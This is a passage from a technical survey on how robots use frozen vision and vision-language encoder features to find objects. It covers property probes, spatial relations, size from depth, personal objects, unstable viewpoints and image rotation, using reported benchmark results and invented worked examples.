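The test used 26 simulated homes with an average of 118 objects each. The probes covered 47 categories and properties, including material, size and surface finish, and the test requests combined these in 17 ways that had not occurred in training. Matching the whole request directly with SigLIP put a correct object first in 46.4% of cases and among the first five in 83.9%. It often ranked first an object that matched only part of the request. The trained probes put a correct object first in 77.8% of cases.

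Training alone does not account for the gain, since a network that received the same training data but returned one score for the whole request reached 62.6%. When the team kept the separate scores but replaced the probes with cosine similarities to phrases such as "a photo of an object made of wood", accuracy fell to 35.7%, below direct matching. The table gives the percentage of requests for which a correct object ranked first.

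| Request | Direct matching | Separate text scores | Trained single score | Trained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| category only | 78.5 | 87.3 | 95.5 | 98.7 |
| category and material | 59.4 | 37.5 | 50.6 | 75.0 |
| category and size | 65.3 | 49.0 | 60.0 | 73.7 |
| category and surface finish | 38.0 | 2.0 | 44.0 | 53.5 |
| broad category and one property | 39.4 | 29.4 | 62.0 | 79.6 |
| three properties or categories | 24.3 | 2.5 | 38.5 | 60.5 |

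The separate text scores worked well for categories and almost completely failed for surface finish. Splitting a request into parts is useful only if the score for each part is reliable. The rows for material, size and finish are somewhat weaker evidence than the others, because each tests only one combination (fabric chairs, medium-sized ceiling lamps and glossy tables).

### Present but out of reach

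SNARE and FRAME both show that a frozen feature can contain information that text matching does not use. Zero-shot matching and a linear probe both compute a weighted sum of the feature's numbers, but matching takes its weights from the text vector, while the probe learns them from labelled examples. If the probe succeeds where matching fails, the text vector gives the relevant numbers too little weight. The probes in FRAME are small networks with two hidden layers, so they can also use combinations of numbers that no single weighted sum captures.

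A probe can score well without detecting the property it is named after. In *FRAME*, the size probes had an average precision of 0.877, where 1 means that every object with the property ranks above every object without it. But a picture of a single object may not show how large it is, so the probes may have learned that beds are large and table lamps are small. This is useful for many requests, but not for finding the larger of two lamps.

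A test on crops from real room scans supports this suspicion. Average precision for size was 0.132, only modestly above the 0.060 expected from random ranking. It was much higher for materials (0.494, against 0.078 for random ranking) and categories (0.456, against 0.046). But the scans provided only 739 training objects, so a probe trained on more examples might have found size information that this one missed.

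Material was the weakest group in the simulated homes, with an average precision of 0.505. The map held one standard view of each object, and a painted wooden shelf can look like metal or plastic from one side. A robot that moves around the shelf may see more, but its views will be less clean than the simulated ones.

Like the one-word classifiers of the earliest systems, probes need labelled examples for each property. A robot could use probes for the properties people mention often and text matching for the rest, but it would need to put both kinds of score on a common scale.

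### Relations between objects

A relation depends on at least two objects, and "left of" also depends on a viewpoint. If a feature describes only a mug, no probe on that feature can determine whether the mug is to the left of a kettle, because moving the kettle to the other side changes the answer but not the mug's pixels.

Let a and b be the positions of two objects on the table, and let l be a vector of length 1 that points left from the chosen viewpoint. Then a is to the left of b if

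(a − b) · l > 0

If mug a is at (1, 2) and kettle b is at (3, 2), then a − b = (−2, 0). For a person on the near side of the table, left is (−1, 0), and the dot product of the two vectors is 2, so the mug is to the left of the kettle. For a person on the far side, left is (1, 0) and the dot product is −2, so the mug is to the right, and both people are correct. A crop of the mug wide enough to include the kettle would show the kettle on opposite sides in the two views, so merging the views would blur the relation.

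Madhavaram, Sengar and colleagues (2026), in *VIZOR*, remove the dependence on the observer by giving each object its own viewpoint. Their system works on a 3D scan of a room:

1. It divides the scan into objects and renders each object from several directions.
2. A vision-language model compares these pictures with a reference picture of the front of such an object and chooses the front view.
3. Geometric rules use the front direction and the objects' positions to assign relations such as "behind" or "left".
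4. To answer a request, a language model reads the list of objects and the most relevant relations.

If a chair faces north, the lamp to its west is always on the chair's left, wherever the robot stands. In two scanned rooms, VIZOR answered 67% of 30 complex spatial requests correctly. CLIP matching on a ConceptGraphs map answered 20%, and a language model reading that map's captions answered 28%. Both systems with language models used the same kind, so VIZOR's explicit relations probably account for much of the gain, although VIZOR also gave its language model richer object descriptions.

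The method depends on finding an object's front, which many objects, such as round tables and bowls, don't have. When several directions look equally suitable, the system picks the one that points most directly towards the centre of the room. It assigned wrong relations in 241 (about 38%) of 638 cases that involved symmetrical objects. In eight scanned rooms, human judges accepted on average 65% of the chosen fronts and 67% of the relations.

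A consistent definition may also differ from the one a speaker has in mind. Someone facing a chair may use "left of the chair" to mean the side on their own left, which is the chair's right. *Where to Look Matters* (2026) explains that Nr3D, a collection of descriptions from a two-player guessing game, separates descriptions that require a specific viewpoint from those that do not. Madhavaram and colleagues report 57.7% accuracy on descriptions that need no specific viewpoint and 43.0% on those that do. VLM-Grounder, an earlier method that also needs no training on the task, scored 49.4% and 45.8%, respectively.

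VIZOR's improvement thus came entirely from descriptions that do not depend on the viewpoint. To interpret descriptions that do, a robot has to know or guess where the speaker is standing. It could then use the speaker's left in the formula above instead of the chair's, and ask the speaker if the two answers differ.

### Size and distance

Identifying "the large mug" also requires a comparison, which one picture may not provide. An object of width W at distance d appears F·W/d pixels wide, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. With F = 600, a mug 8 centimetres wide at 0.8 metres and a mug 12 centimetres wide at 1.2 metres both appear 60 pixels wide. If a system enlarges each crop to a standard size before encoding it, it also removes the difference in pixel width between two mugs at the same distance. The feature may still reflect indirect cues, such as the size of the handle relative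 to the cup.

A robot with a depth camera can measure the distance to the mug. *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (Saccon, Faraci and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with asking vision-language models for distances. The researchers photographed 151 arrangements of objects on a table and asked six models to name the objects, with a list of names to choose from, locate them in the image and estimate their distance from the camera. GPT 5.4 found 95.9% of the names, but its median error in distance was 152 millimetres. Averaged over the six models, the median error was 192 millimetres.

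The team then used the models only to supply the names. A segmentation model outlined each object, and the team took the distance from the median depth reading inside the outline. The average median error fell to 12 millimetres, and GPT 5.4 still found 94.1% of the names. Even without a depth camera, a specialised network that estimates depth from a colour image reduced the error to 71 millimetres.

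Saccon and colleagues measured distance and position, not size, but the formula shows how errors in distance would affect estimates of size. If the robot overestimates the distance to the first mug by 192 millimetres, it will estimate the width at 9.9 centimetres instead of 8. With an error of 12 millimetres, the estimate is 8.1. Some errors were much larger than the median. With GPT 5.4 and the depth camera, the root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, was still 84 millimetres. One likely cause is an outline around the wrong object.

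For requests about relations and sizes, a map that stores each object's position and dimensions is therefore a more promising remedy than a better text encoder. Once the robot has found the right objects, it can use the map to answer these requests with simple geometry.

### Particular objects

"My cup" refers to one particular cup without describing its appearance. A detailed description may help, but two cups can differ in ways that are hard to put into words. Pictures of the cup avoid this problem.

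In *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, Lee, Mo and Han (2026) give the robot about five photographs of the user's object. When the user asks for "my cup", Grounding DINO finds all the cups in the camera image. DINOv2 then turns each cup and each photograph into a feature. The system matches each photograph to the cup with the highest cosine similarity and chooses the cup with the most matches. It breaks ties by average similarity.

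Voting and averaging can give different answers. Suppose three of the photographs show a pattern on the person's cup and two show its plain back. The table gives invented similarities for two cups in a scene where the pattern faces the camera.

| Cup | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 | Average | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the person's cup | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 3 |
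| a plain cup | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 2 |

Averaging picks the plain cup because it looks moderately similar in every photograph, while voting picks the right cup because it is the best match for most of them. Voting could also fail if the pattern faced away from the camera or if most of the photographs showed the back.

The robot's policy cannot use the photographs directly, so the system colours the chosen cup in the camera image and changes "my cup" to a phrase such as "the red cup". The policy stays frozen. A tracker keeps the colour on the same cup as the arm moves.

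On a real robot arm, each task had one target and two similar objects of the same category. The unaided policy selected the right object in 30% of trials, about the same as guessing. Adding a written description or a learned token for the object raised this to 40–45%, and the full system reached 80%. In trials where the robot also had to pick up the object and put it somewhere, success rose from 18.8% to 58.8%.

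The learned token improved the robot's actions only a little, even though Lee and colleagues trained it until the model could recognise the object in more than 95% of questions about still images. Recognising the object therefore did not guarantee that the policy would act on it. Colouring the object worked better, apparently because the policy had already learned to follow colour words.

With a single camera, matching rarely caused failures. In the two simulated single-camera settings, errors in finding the object accounted for 13% and 21% of the failures, or about 5% and 4% of all trials. These settings included only six personal objects. DINOv2 did much worse at recognising particular objects in the SteerViT test described earlier, but here it only had to tell apart a few candidates that a detector had already isolated.

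Results with several cameras varied more between objects. In a simulated selection task with three cameras, the system found a leather bag in 89.2% of trials but a cup in only 60.8%. It matches the object separately in each camera's image, so it can choose different cups in different images. These mismatches caused 59% of the failures in this simulation and 51% on the real robot. Combining the evidence from all cameras before choosing an object might prevent many of them, but the robot would first have to work out which cups in different images are the same cup.

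### Uses and hidden properties

Some properties are not visible at all, and others are visible only from certain angles. Thomason and colleagues open with a request for a wireless mouse. One picture may not show whether the mouse has a cable, because the cable could be on the far side, but a second view might. The robot could also read the model name on the mouse and look it up, so "wireless" may require background knowledge as well as vision.

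A visible property may accompany an invisible one. In *FRAME*, a probe for whether an object has movable parts reached an average precision of 0.949 in the simulated homes. Nothing in the pictures moved, but cabinets have doors and drawers, which a probe can learn to associate with movement. For the same reason, a robot can often guess what an object is for. On five requests that named a use, Madhavaram and colleagues report success rates of 43% for CLIP matching, 57% for a language model reading ConceptGraphs captions and 80% for VIZOR. Five requests are too few to rank the methods reliably, though the result agrees with the earlier finding that language models handle uses better than direct matching does.

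"Heavy" can be harder to link to an object because weight isn't always visible. If two closed metal kettles look identical and only one is full, an encoder gives both the same feature. No text vector, probe or larger language model can then distinguish them using the image alone, so the robot has to lift them. Thomason and colleagues cite earlier systems that linked words such as "heavy" and "rattling" to the forces and sounds of handling an object. A map could store such measurements next to the visual feature, but only for objects the robot had already handled.

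"Graspable here" applies to a place on an object, and only for a particular gripper. A handle that suits a narrow gripper may be too small for a wide one, and a mug pushed against the wall may leave no room for either. Thomason and colleagues suggest, but did not test, linking descriptions to sets of points where a gripper can hold an object, since their 3D models come from a collection that includes such points. F3RM's grasping errors show that the robot cannot always grasp a place with similar visual features.

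## Changes of viewpoint

A robot that drives around a table sees the same mug from many sides, and its encoder produces a slightly different feature each time. Most of these differences are too small to change which object the robot picks. From a few angles, however, the feature changes so much that the match fails. This helps explain why CLIP did better in the SNARE tests when it had eight views of each object. (Turning the image in its own plane is a separate problem.)

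### Stable, rare and accidental views

A view is stable if a small camera movement hardly changes the feature. Unstable views fall roughly into two groups, rare and accidental. A rare view shows the object from an angle that seldom occurs in the training data, such as a chair from below. An accidental view hides the object's structure because of how the camera lines up with the object. For example, a painting 60 centimetres wide and 3 centimetres deep looks like a 3-centimetre strip when seen exactly edge-on. If the camera moves 5 degrees around it, about 5 centimetres of canvas come into view (60 × sin 5°).

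Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, turned this idea into a score. Let f(v) be the feature of view v, and let N(v) be the set of views within a small distance of v. The instability score is the average cosine distance to those neighbours:

instability(v) = (1/|N(v)|) Σ (1 − cos(f(v), f(u))), summed over all u in N(v)

In an invented example, each view's neighbours are the views 5 degrees to either side. The edge-on view of the painting has cosines of 0.60 and 0.64 with its neighbours, so the distances are 0.40 and 0.36 and the score is 0.38. The front view has cosines of 0.98 and 0.96, so its score is 0.03. With a threshold of 0.20, the edge-on view is unstable and the front view is stable.

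The view just beside the edge-on one may have distances of 0.40 and 0.04. Its score is 0.22, so it also counts as unstable, although its feature may be usable. To reduce such duplicates when training a detector for unstable views, Michalkiewicz and colleagues kept only the most unstable view in each neighbourhood.

The score measures how fast the feature changes, not whether it leads to the right name. For example, a mug might have a radius of 4 centimetres and a handle that reaches 7 centimetres from the centre. From a distant camera at the mug's own height, the body hides the handle whenever the handle points within 35 degrees of directly away from the camera, because 7 × sin 35° is about 4. The handle is invisible from almost a fifth of directions around the mug. In the middle of that range, the neighbouring views don't show the handle either, so the score is low. But a robot looking for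 "the mug with the wide handle" can't see the handle from there.

### How well encoders name each kind of view

Michalkiewicz and colleagues applied the score to nine encoders, including CLIP, SigLIP, DINO and DINOv2. Their main collection contains renderings of 8,200 household objects in 103 categories, with 72 views of each object, 5 degrees apart. For each encoder, they called the 3% of views with the highest scores unstable. They divided these views into two clusters by their features and labelled the tighter cluster accidental, since objects that look like thin strips tend to have similar features. The second collection contains frames from videos people filmed while walking around real objects.

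The table shows how often CLIP named the object correctly, in percent. It also gives the results of a linear probe trained on CLIP's frozen features and tested on different objects.

| Test | Stable | Rare | Accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renderings, right name among the top five | 68.7 | 42.6 | 3.0 |
| Renderings, right name first | 40.2 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Renderings, linear probe | 89.6 | 74.0 | 63.2 |
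| Real objects, right name first | 78.6 | 68.5 | 48.4 |
| Real objects, linear probe | 98.8 | 95.2 | 77.5 |

For the renderings, the top-five score is the fairer measure of naming because some categories overlap. The score for accidental views is 3.0%, below the 4.9% expected from picking five of the 103 names at random, so CLIP must systematically match these views with the wrong words. The vision-language model LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's features, described one dresser in an accidental view as a book.

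The losses were much smaller for real objects. The videos show surroundings that can help a model name the object, and some of their unstable views are merely blurred or partly covered. The exact percentages also depend on how well the clustering worked. When a person labelled 2,000 of the renderings as accidental or not, CLIP's clusters agreed with 69% of the labels and DINO's with 88%.

The sets of accidental views overlapped moderately between encoders, and the sets of rare views overlapped very little. The average overlap between two encoders' sets (the views in both, divided by the views in either) was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. This is expected because the object's shape and the camera's position determine whether a view is accidental, while rarity also depends on each encoder's training data. A robot with two different encoders could therefore use one to correct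 the other on many rare views, but both would often fail on the same accidental ones.

"Rare" is only an approximate name for the second group. In the version published in October 2025, Michalkiewicz and colleagues call it "other" instead of "out-of-distribution", and say it includes sudden changes in lighting and objects seen from behind or upside down.

### Whether the information is there at all

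A strip 3 centimetres wide may not contain enough information to identify a painting. If so, no encoder could recognise the painting from it, and the low accuracy on accidental views would be due to the viewing geometry rather than to the features or the matching.

The linear probe's results show that this can't be the whole explanation. Using CLIP's own features, the probe classified 63.2% of the accidental views correctly, while direct matching ranked the right name first for 0.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from the comparison with text. However, the mix of objects may have raised the probe's score. If most accidental views in the collection show paintings, a probe can do well by labelling every thin strip a painting. That would be a sensible guess in a similar home, but it would be wrong for a tray standing on its side.

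The strength of the objection also depends on the request. A thin strip may be enough to recognise a painting as a painting, but not to tell which painting it is. If a person asks for the painting with the boats, the robot has to move, however good its encoder is.

*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that people with unlimited time recognize objects in unusual poses better than vision-only networks do. The study rendered 51 objects upright and in unusual rotations, without a background, and offered two possible names for each picture. People chose the right name for 98.9% of the rotated objects, and the best of five vision-only networks did so for 70.1%, where guessing would give 50%. About half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network had already misnamed, which put the networks at a disadvantage.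 On the other half, the best vision-only network reached 82%, while people were almost perfect.

The pictures therefore contained enough information to identify the objects, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a vision-language model from 2024, scored 97.7%. When people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy fell close to that of the networks. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people need additional mental processing for unusual poses. An encoder, by contrast, uses the same amount of computation for every picture.

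### Matching patches from one angle to another

Naming tests like these use a feature of the whole image, but a robot that has to find the outline of a mug, or its handle, depends on patch features. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested how well patch features carry over to a new angle. They used photographs of real objects in 15 categories, such as sofas, sinks and toy cats, taken at seven angles from 0 to 90 degrees.

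The test involves no text and no training:

1. A frozen encoder computes the patch features of photographs from one or more reference angles.
2. The system stores each feature with the patch's correct label, which is one of the 15 categories or "background".
3. For each patch in a photograph from another angle, it finds the 30 stored patches with the highest cosine similarity.
4. It combines their labels, giving more weight to closer matches.

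The score is again mean intersection over union, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares memories that have four reference angles (0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees) with memories that have only one (0 degrees). In each case, the test photographs came from the remaining angles.

| Encoder | Four reference angles | One reference angle |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
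| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.564 | 0.481 |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 |

C-RADIOv2 learned to imitate several other encoders, and TIPS learned from images and captions with extra training for patch features. DINOv3 led SigLIP 2 by 0.292 with one reference angle, but it already led by 0.245 with four, so most of the gap had little to do with large turns. TIPS started above SigLIP 2 but lost far more from the change of angle.

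Most of the loss came with the first small turns. Every encoder's score dropped most between 15 and 30 degrees and declined more slowly after that. This drop was about 2% of the 0-degree score for DINOv3, 3% for CLIP, 5.5% for SigLIP 2 and 11.5% for TIPS. A robot that learned to recognize a mug from one photograph may therefore lose accuracy after a small change of viewpoint.

These results come from matching patches with other patches, so they do not directly show how well patches match words. The test did not use SigLIP 2's text encoder. A patch on the back of a sofa might have few close neighbours among patches from the front and still match the word "sofa" well. Patches might also match each other well across views but match words poorly. CLIP came close to DINOv2 in this test, but its patches matched text far worse than DINOv2's did in the comparison with dino.txt.

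Scores also varied widely between objects. Thin objects, such as coat racks and guitar stands, scored poorly with every encoder, while broccoli and durian fruit, which look similar from all sides, scored well. Many of the reference outlines for beds were wrong, so part of the measured error came from the outlines rather than the encoders.

It helps to photograph an object from several sides when teaching a robot by example. With TIPS, storing about three times as many patches from a single angle raised the score by only 0.025, while spreading the same number of patches over four angles raised it by 0.205. The four-angle test was also easier, because no test photograph was more than 15 degrees from a reference. DINOv3, which performs better at new angles, gained only 0.036 from the four-angle memory.

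### Why some views cause trouble

One likely cause is that people usually photograph objects such as sofas from the front, and seldom from behind or below. *Omniview-Tuning* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2024) attributes CLIP's weakness with unusual viewpoints to the resulting gaps in its training data. This narrow coverage would also explain some specific mistakes, such as LLaVA-1.5 taking a mattress for a computer. Michalkiewicz and colleagues suggest that closed laptops are much more common than mattresses in training photographs from that angle.

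The network design and the training method probably matter as well as the photographs, since encoders trained on similar photographs can have trouble with different views. CLIP and SigLIP both learned from captioned web images, but their sets of rare views overlap by only 0.07, less than those of CLIP and DINO (0.14). The "other" group may also be too mixed to have a single cause.

Training on captions should make CLIP's image features more invariant to viewpoint, but only for the angles that people photographed. Few captions mention the camera angle, so photographs of a mug from different sides often have much the same caption, and CLIP's loss pulls their features towards similar text embeddings. But the loss does little to make the encoder represent how one side of the mug relates to another.

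DINO is trained without captions that could connect two photographs of the same mug. Its loss compares crops of a single image, so it never directly rewards similar features for the mug's front and back. Video in which the camera moves around objects provides more views, but this is apparently not enough if the loss does not make good use of them. *The Diashow Paradox* (Duc, Sonnweber et al., 2025) compared image and video encoders and found no consistent advantage for video training on tasks that involve 3D understanding. The paper suggests that the quality of video data and the difficulty of training on it may be responsible.

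### Training on several views

*DINOCULAR* (Almukhamedov, Azirar and Blum, August 2026) introduces an encoder that is explicitly trained to connect different views of an object. The encoder takes a depth value for each pixel as well as the colour image. During training, it receives two photographs of the same object from different sides, and known 3D positions are used to identify which patches show the same spot. An added loss trains the encoder to make each patch's feature more similar to that of its true match than to those of other patches. The rest of the training follows DINO and DINOv2.

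The comparison with other patches was essential. When the team fine-tuned a model only to make partners similar, the share of points it matched correctly across large turns fell from 17.9% to 11.4%, and its segmentation score from 40.2 to 11.1. A network can satisfy such a loss by giving all patches nearly the same feature, but those features are then useless for telling one spot from another.

The main test takes points in one photograph, finds the most similar feature to each in a second photograph, and checks whether that feature lies at the right place. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for large changes of viewpoint, first for single objects (the NAVI collection) and then for rooms (ScanNet).

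| Encoder | NAVI, 90–120 degrees | ScanNet, 60–180 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Small DINOcular without training across views | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Small DINOcular | 25.3 | 16.5 |
| Small DINOcular without depth | 23.4 | 11.9 |
| DINOv2, medium size | 32.0 | 11.2 |
| DINOv3, medium size | 25.4 | 15.7 |

In the first two rows, the full model was also trained on more data, 3.9 million images against 1.3 million. But another version, trained on the larger set without the loss across views, reached only 15.6% and 4.9%, so the additional images alone do not explain the gain. This is consistent with the disappointing results of video training. Depth helped little with single objects and more in cluttered rooms.

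DINOv2 still leads on single objects. It learned from about 36 times as many images as DINOcular, so a large and varied collection can partly replace explicit training across views. Training across views also made DINOcular slightly worse at recognising categories, lowering its segmentation score on ADE20K from 36.0 to 33.9.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) supports the approach with a different kind of test. It reports that models trained on several views of natural scenes matched human accuracy at judging 3D shape, with no training on that task. Like the tests of DINOcular, this one did not examine the link to words.

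### Tuning CLIP for new viewpoints

Omniview-Tuning starts from a model that already has a text encoder, but the training data is hard to get. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* points out that collecting enough photographs of unusual poses is hardly practical when leading networks train on hundreds of millions of images. Ruan and colleagues instead rendered about 24,500 3D models from 100 random angles each and added frames from videos of real objects, which gave them 4.6 million images of almost 95,000 objects.

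The researchers needed a caption for every image, but the captioning model had the same weakness they were trying to fix, calling the same couch a bed from some angles. They therefore gave the model the correct category and asked it to describe the rest.

The training keeps CLIP's text encoder frozen and adds a term to the contrastive loss:

L = L(contrastive) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ max(d(zᵢⱼ, cᵢ) + m, 0)

Here zᵢⱼ is the feature of object i in view j, d is cosine distance, and λ and m are constants. The anchor cᵢ is a weighted average of the object's views that gives more weight to views with close neighbours. The inner sum covers only the five views farthest from the anchor. If most views of a mug lie within 0.1 of the anchor and the view from above lies at 0.4, the added term acts on the view from above but not on most of the others. Ruan and colleagues chose this design to avoid disturbing features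 that already worked. It also saves computation.

Average accuracy on four viewpoint tests rose by 8.9 to 10.2 percentage points for three sizes of OpenCLIP, a public version of CLIP. The largest model's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 69.8% on ImageNet-V+, a set of rendered objects, but only from 52.4% to 57.3% on photographs of objects in unusual poses. ImageNet-V+ comes from the same earlier project as some of the training images, so the larger gain may overstate how much a robot would benefit.

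The benefit also depends on the starting model. The largest MetaCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on better-selected data, improved by only 1.8 points on average and got slightly worse on two of the four tests. Accuracy on ordinary tasks sometimes fell. The smallest OpenCLIP dropped from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The largest OpenCLIP lost 4.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 3.2 on ImageNet-R.

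Pulling all views of a mug towards one anchor helps the word "mug" match from every side, but it may weaken the information about which way the mug is facing. A robot that also uses the features for grasping could keep the original encoder for that.

### Looking again

A robot can often avoid the problem by taking another picture. To do this efficiently, it has to detect when its current view is unreliable. It can't compute the instability score directly, because that requires the neighbouring views. Michalkiewicz and colleagues therefore trained a classifier for each encoder to predict from a single feature whether the view is unstable. These classifiers were 82–97% accurate on renderings and 71–77% accurate on real objects.

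These accuracies overstate how useful the warnings would be, because unstable views are uncommon. Suppose 30 of 1,000 views are unstable and the classifier for CLIP is as accurate on both kinds of view as it was overall on renderings, 88.5%. It would detect about 27 of the 30 but also flag about 112 stable views, so only about one warning in five would be correct. At its 72.4% accuracy on real objects, about one in thirteen would be correct. A false warning matters little if the camera is on the robot's wrist, but more if the whole robot has to drive around the table.

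How far the robot needs to move depends on the kind of view. If it stands 1.5 metres from the edge-on painting, moving about 40 centimetres changes the angle by 15 degrees and reveals about 15 centimetres of canvas. To see a handle directly behind a mug, the robot has to go more than 35 degrees around it, or about half a metre at a distance of 80 centimetres. A rare view can extend over an even wider range of angles, and then a second picture from nearby would probably lead to the same mistake.

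*Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (2023) tested CLIP on 144 views of each object in a collection of 3D models and found that its accuracy varied strongly with the view. A robot that looks from a random position may therefore do much worse than one with the best view. But the robot cannot know in advance which view is best, and *The Bare Necessities* showed that picking it from CLIP's scores is hard even when the robot already has all the pictures.

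Choosing a view before seeing it is even harder. *ViewActive* (2024) describes a network that predicts from one image how good the views from all around an object would be. It rates each view by how much of the object is hidden behind its other parts, how varied the visible surfaces are and how much visual detail appears. These criteria don't depend on the request, so a highly rated view of a mug may still hide the label on its bottom, even when the request is about that label.

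The best view for one question can be useless for another. *INSPECT* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses views according to what the robot has to check, such as whether a gear is fully inserted. It learns from recordings of people who wore smart glasses while assembling machines. It keeps the changes of view that settled a question, except those that a robot's camera could not reproduce, such as when the person turned the part by hand. On images of gearboxes, human judges could fully verify the answer in 41.7% of the chosen views, compared with 34.8% when the current view was kept. On recordings of an angle grinder, correct decisions by a frozen recognition model rose from 50.6% to 54.3%. These gains are modest, and the system was still wrong or undecided in nearly half of the angle-grinder cases.

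Newer systems take the request in free text. *I-Perceive* (2026) presents a model that predicts a camera position that should satisfy an instruction, based on the instruction and several images of a room. The model can repeat the prediction after each new picture. *Look Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that predicts a path of 30 camera positions from the instruction, a colour image and a depth image, so that a robot arm can look around before it starts a task. The system doesn't guarantee that the path is the best one or that the arm won't hit anything.

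## Rotated images and objects

When a robot arm moves its wrist camera to get a better look at a mug, it often rolls the camera as well, and the whole kitchen appears tilted in the picture. "Rotation" can also mean that the mug itself has turned. Three cases change the picture in different ways:

- Rolling the camera turns the whole image, so the mug, the table and the wall all turn by the same angle.
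- Tipping an object over leaves the rest of the scene still. If a mug falls sideways as seen from the camera, its pixels turn by 90 degrees while the table stays level. If it falls towards the camera, its opening comes into view.
- Spinning an object on the table shows the camera another side, much as if the robot had driven around it, although a plain round bowl looks the same afterwards.

Spinning therefore changes the viewpoint. Most tests of rotation turn the whole image, because software can do that to any photograph. The best evidence on tipped objects comes from the comparison of people and networks by Ollikka and colleagues, described earlier. They report that four of their five vision-only networks named all 51 objects correctly when the objects were upright, and the fifth missed one, so the many errors with unusual poses came from the poses and not from unfamiliar objects.

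### Why turning a picture changes its features

The design of a vision transformer does not ensure that an image produces the same features after it is rotated. The network's image patches exchange information through attention, which ignores their order. Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) explain in *What DINO Saw* that the network therefore needs a positional encoding to tell it where each patch is. DINO and DINOv2 add a learned vector for each position at the start, while DINOv3 uses the positions in every attention layer.

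Turning an image by a quarter turn changes both where each patch is and the pixels inside it. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a counterclockwise turn moves the patch in row r and column c to row 15 − c and column r. The mug's rim would move from row 2 and column 5 to row 10 and column 2, where it gets a different positional vector. The pixels inside the patch turn too, so a horizontal rim becomes vertical. The network multiplies these pixels by fixed weights, so the vertical rim gives a different result.

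Training could teach the network to ignore rotation, but the usual methods don't. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) reports that DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from random crops that are also flipped left to right, recoloured and blurred. CLIP typically learns from random crops alone. None of these steps rotates the picture; a standing mug is still standing after a left-right flip. Most photographs on the internet are also upright. *Embedding Shift Dissection on CLIP* (Dahal, Murad and Rahimi, 2025) found that a tilt of at most 15 degrees, combined with a small shift and change of size, moved CLIP's features further than a left-right flip did. Because the three changes were applied together, the result doesn't show how much the tilt contributed.

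### Features that change but keep the information

Pawlowsky and colleagues tested how rotating photographs by 90 degrees affects a linear probe that labels their regions. They trained the probe on DINOv2's patch features from upright photographs. For the test, they rotated each photograph, computed its patch features and moved the features back to their upright positions before applying the probe. The mean intersection over union fell from 0.762 to 0.456. Shifting the photographs sideways barely changed it (0.760).

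Removing the positional encoding, an obvious possible cause of the loss, did not help. The team had also retrained a copy of DINOv2 without it, and that copy's score still fell from 0.757 to 0.436. The order of the patches makes no difference to this copy, and a quarter turn of a square picture moves whole patches onto whole patches, so its entire loss must come from the pixels turning inside the patches.

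*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* measured the cosine similarity between encoders' features for written characters and for the same characters rotated by up to 90 degrees. The characters were printed and handwritten English letters and Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 scripts. Similarity stayed high up to about 30 degrees and then declined for every encoder, most steeply for DINOv2 and less for SigLIP.

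Yet the features still contained the angle. The same study joined the features of the original and the turned character and trained a linear probe to pick the angle from nine options. On scripts absent from training, the probe was right in 93.3% of cases with DINOv2, 83.1% with CLIP and 78.3% with SigLIP, where guessing would give 11.1%. DINOv2's features changed most and also revealed the angle best. (The probe may have had some help from the software, since turning an image by anything other than 90 degrees blurs it slightly.)

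Mason and colleagues tested whether features can distinguish a rotated object from a rotated mirror image of it. For each task, they generated 20,000 pairs of pictures showing strings of characters, fruit on a table or figures made of cubes. They trained a small network to judge each pair from the features of one encoder layer. Accuracy usually peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the last one. Only the largest DINOv3 model tested had any success with cube figures rotated freely in space, and only around layer 18. The character strings are most like rotated images, because the cubes and fruit were shown from new viewpoints. For these strings, all the models had the information in earlier layers, but only CLIP and DINOv3 kept it to the last layer.

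Success at this task doesn't prove that a feature records the angle, because a feature could be the same for every rotation of the letter "b" and still differ for its mirror image, "d". Mason and colleagues found more direct evidence when they turned one cube figure through a full circle. The features from layer 16 of the largest DINOv2 and DINOv3 models formed a ring ordered by angle, but those from layer 3 did not.

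A small invented feature shows how all these results can be true at once. Let a mug turned by the angle θ have the feature

z(θ) = (0.8, 0.6·cos θ, 0.6·sin θ)

Suppose three numbers represent an image of a mug. The first stands for "mug", and the other two trace a circle as the mug turns. The cosine similarity between the upright mug and one turned by an angle θ is 0.64 + 0.36·cos θ, which is 0.95 at 30 degrees, 0.64 at 90 and 0.28 at 180. Similarity falls as the mug turns further from upright, even though the last two numbers determine the angle exactly.

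Suppose a probe trained only on upright pictures has learned to classify a picture as a mug when the first two numbers add up to more than 1. The sum is 1.4 for the upright mug but 0.8 after a quarter turn, so the probe fails. A probe also trained on turned pictures could learn to use only the first number, which would give the right answer at every angle. The drop from 0.762 to 0.456 therefore shows that a rule learned on upright features does not carry over to turned ones, though the turned features may still contain the categories.

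### Same object or different object

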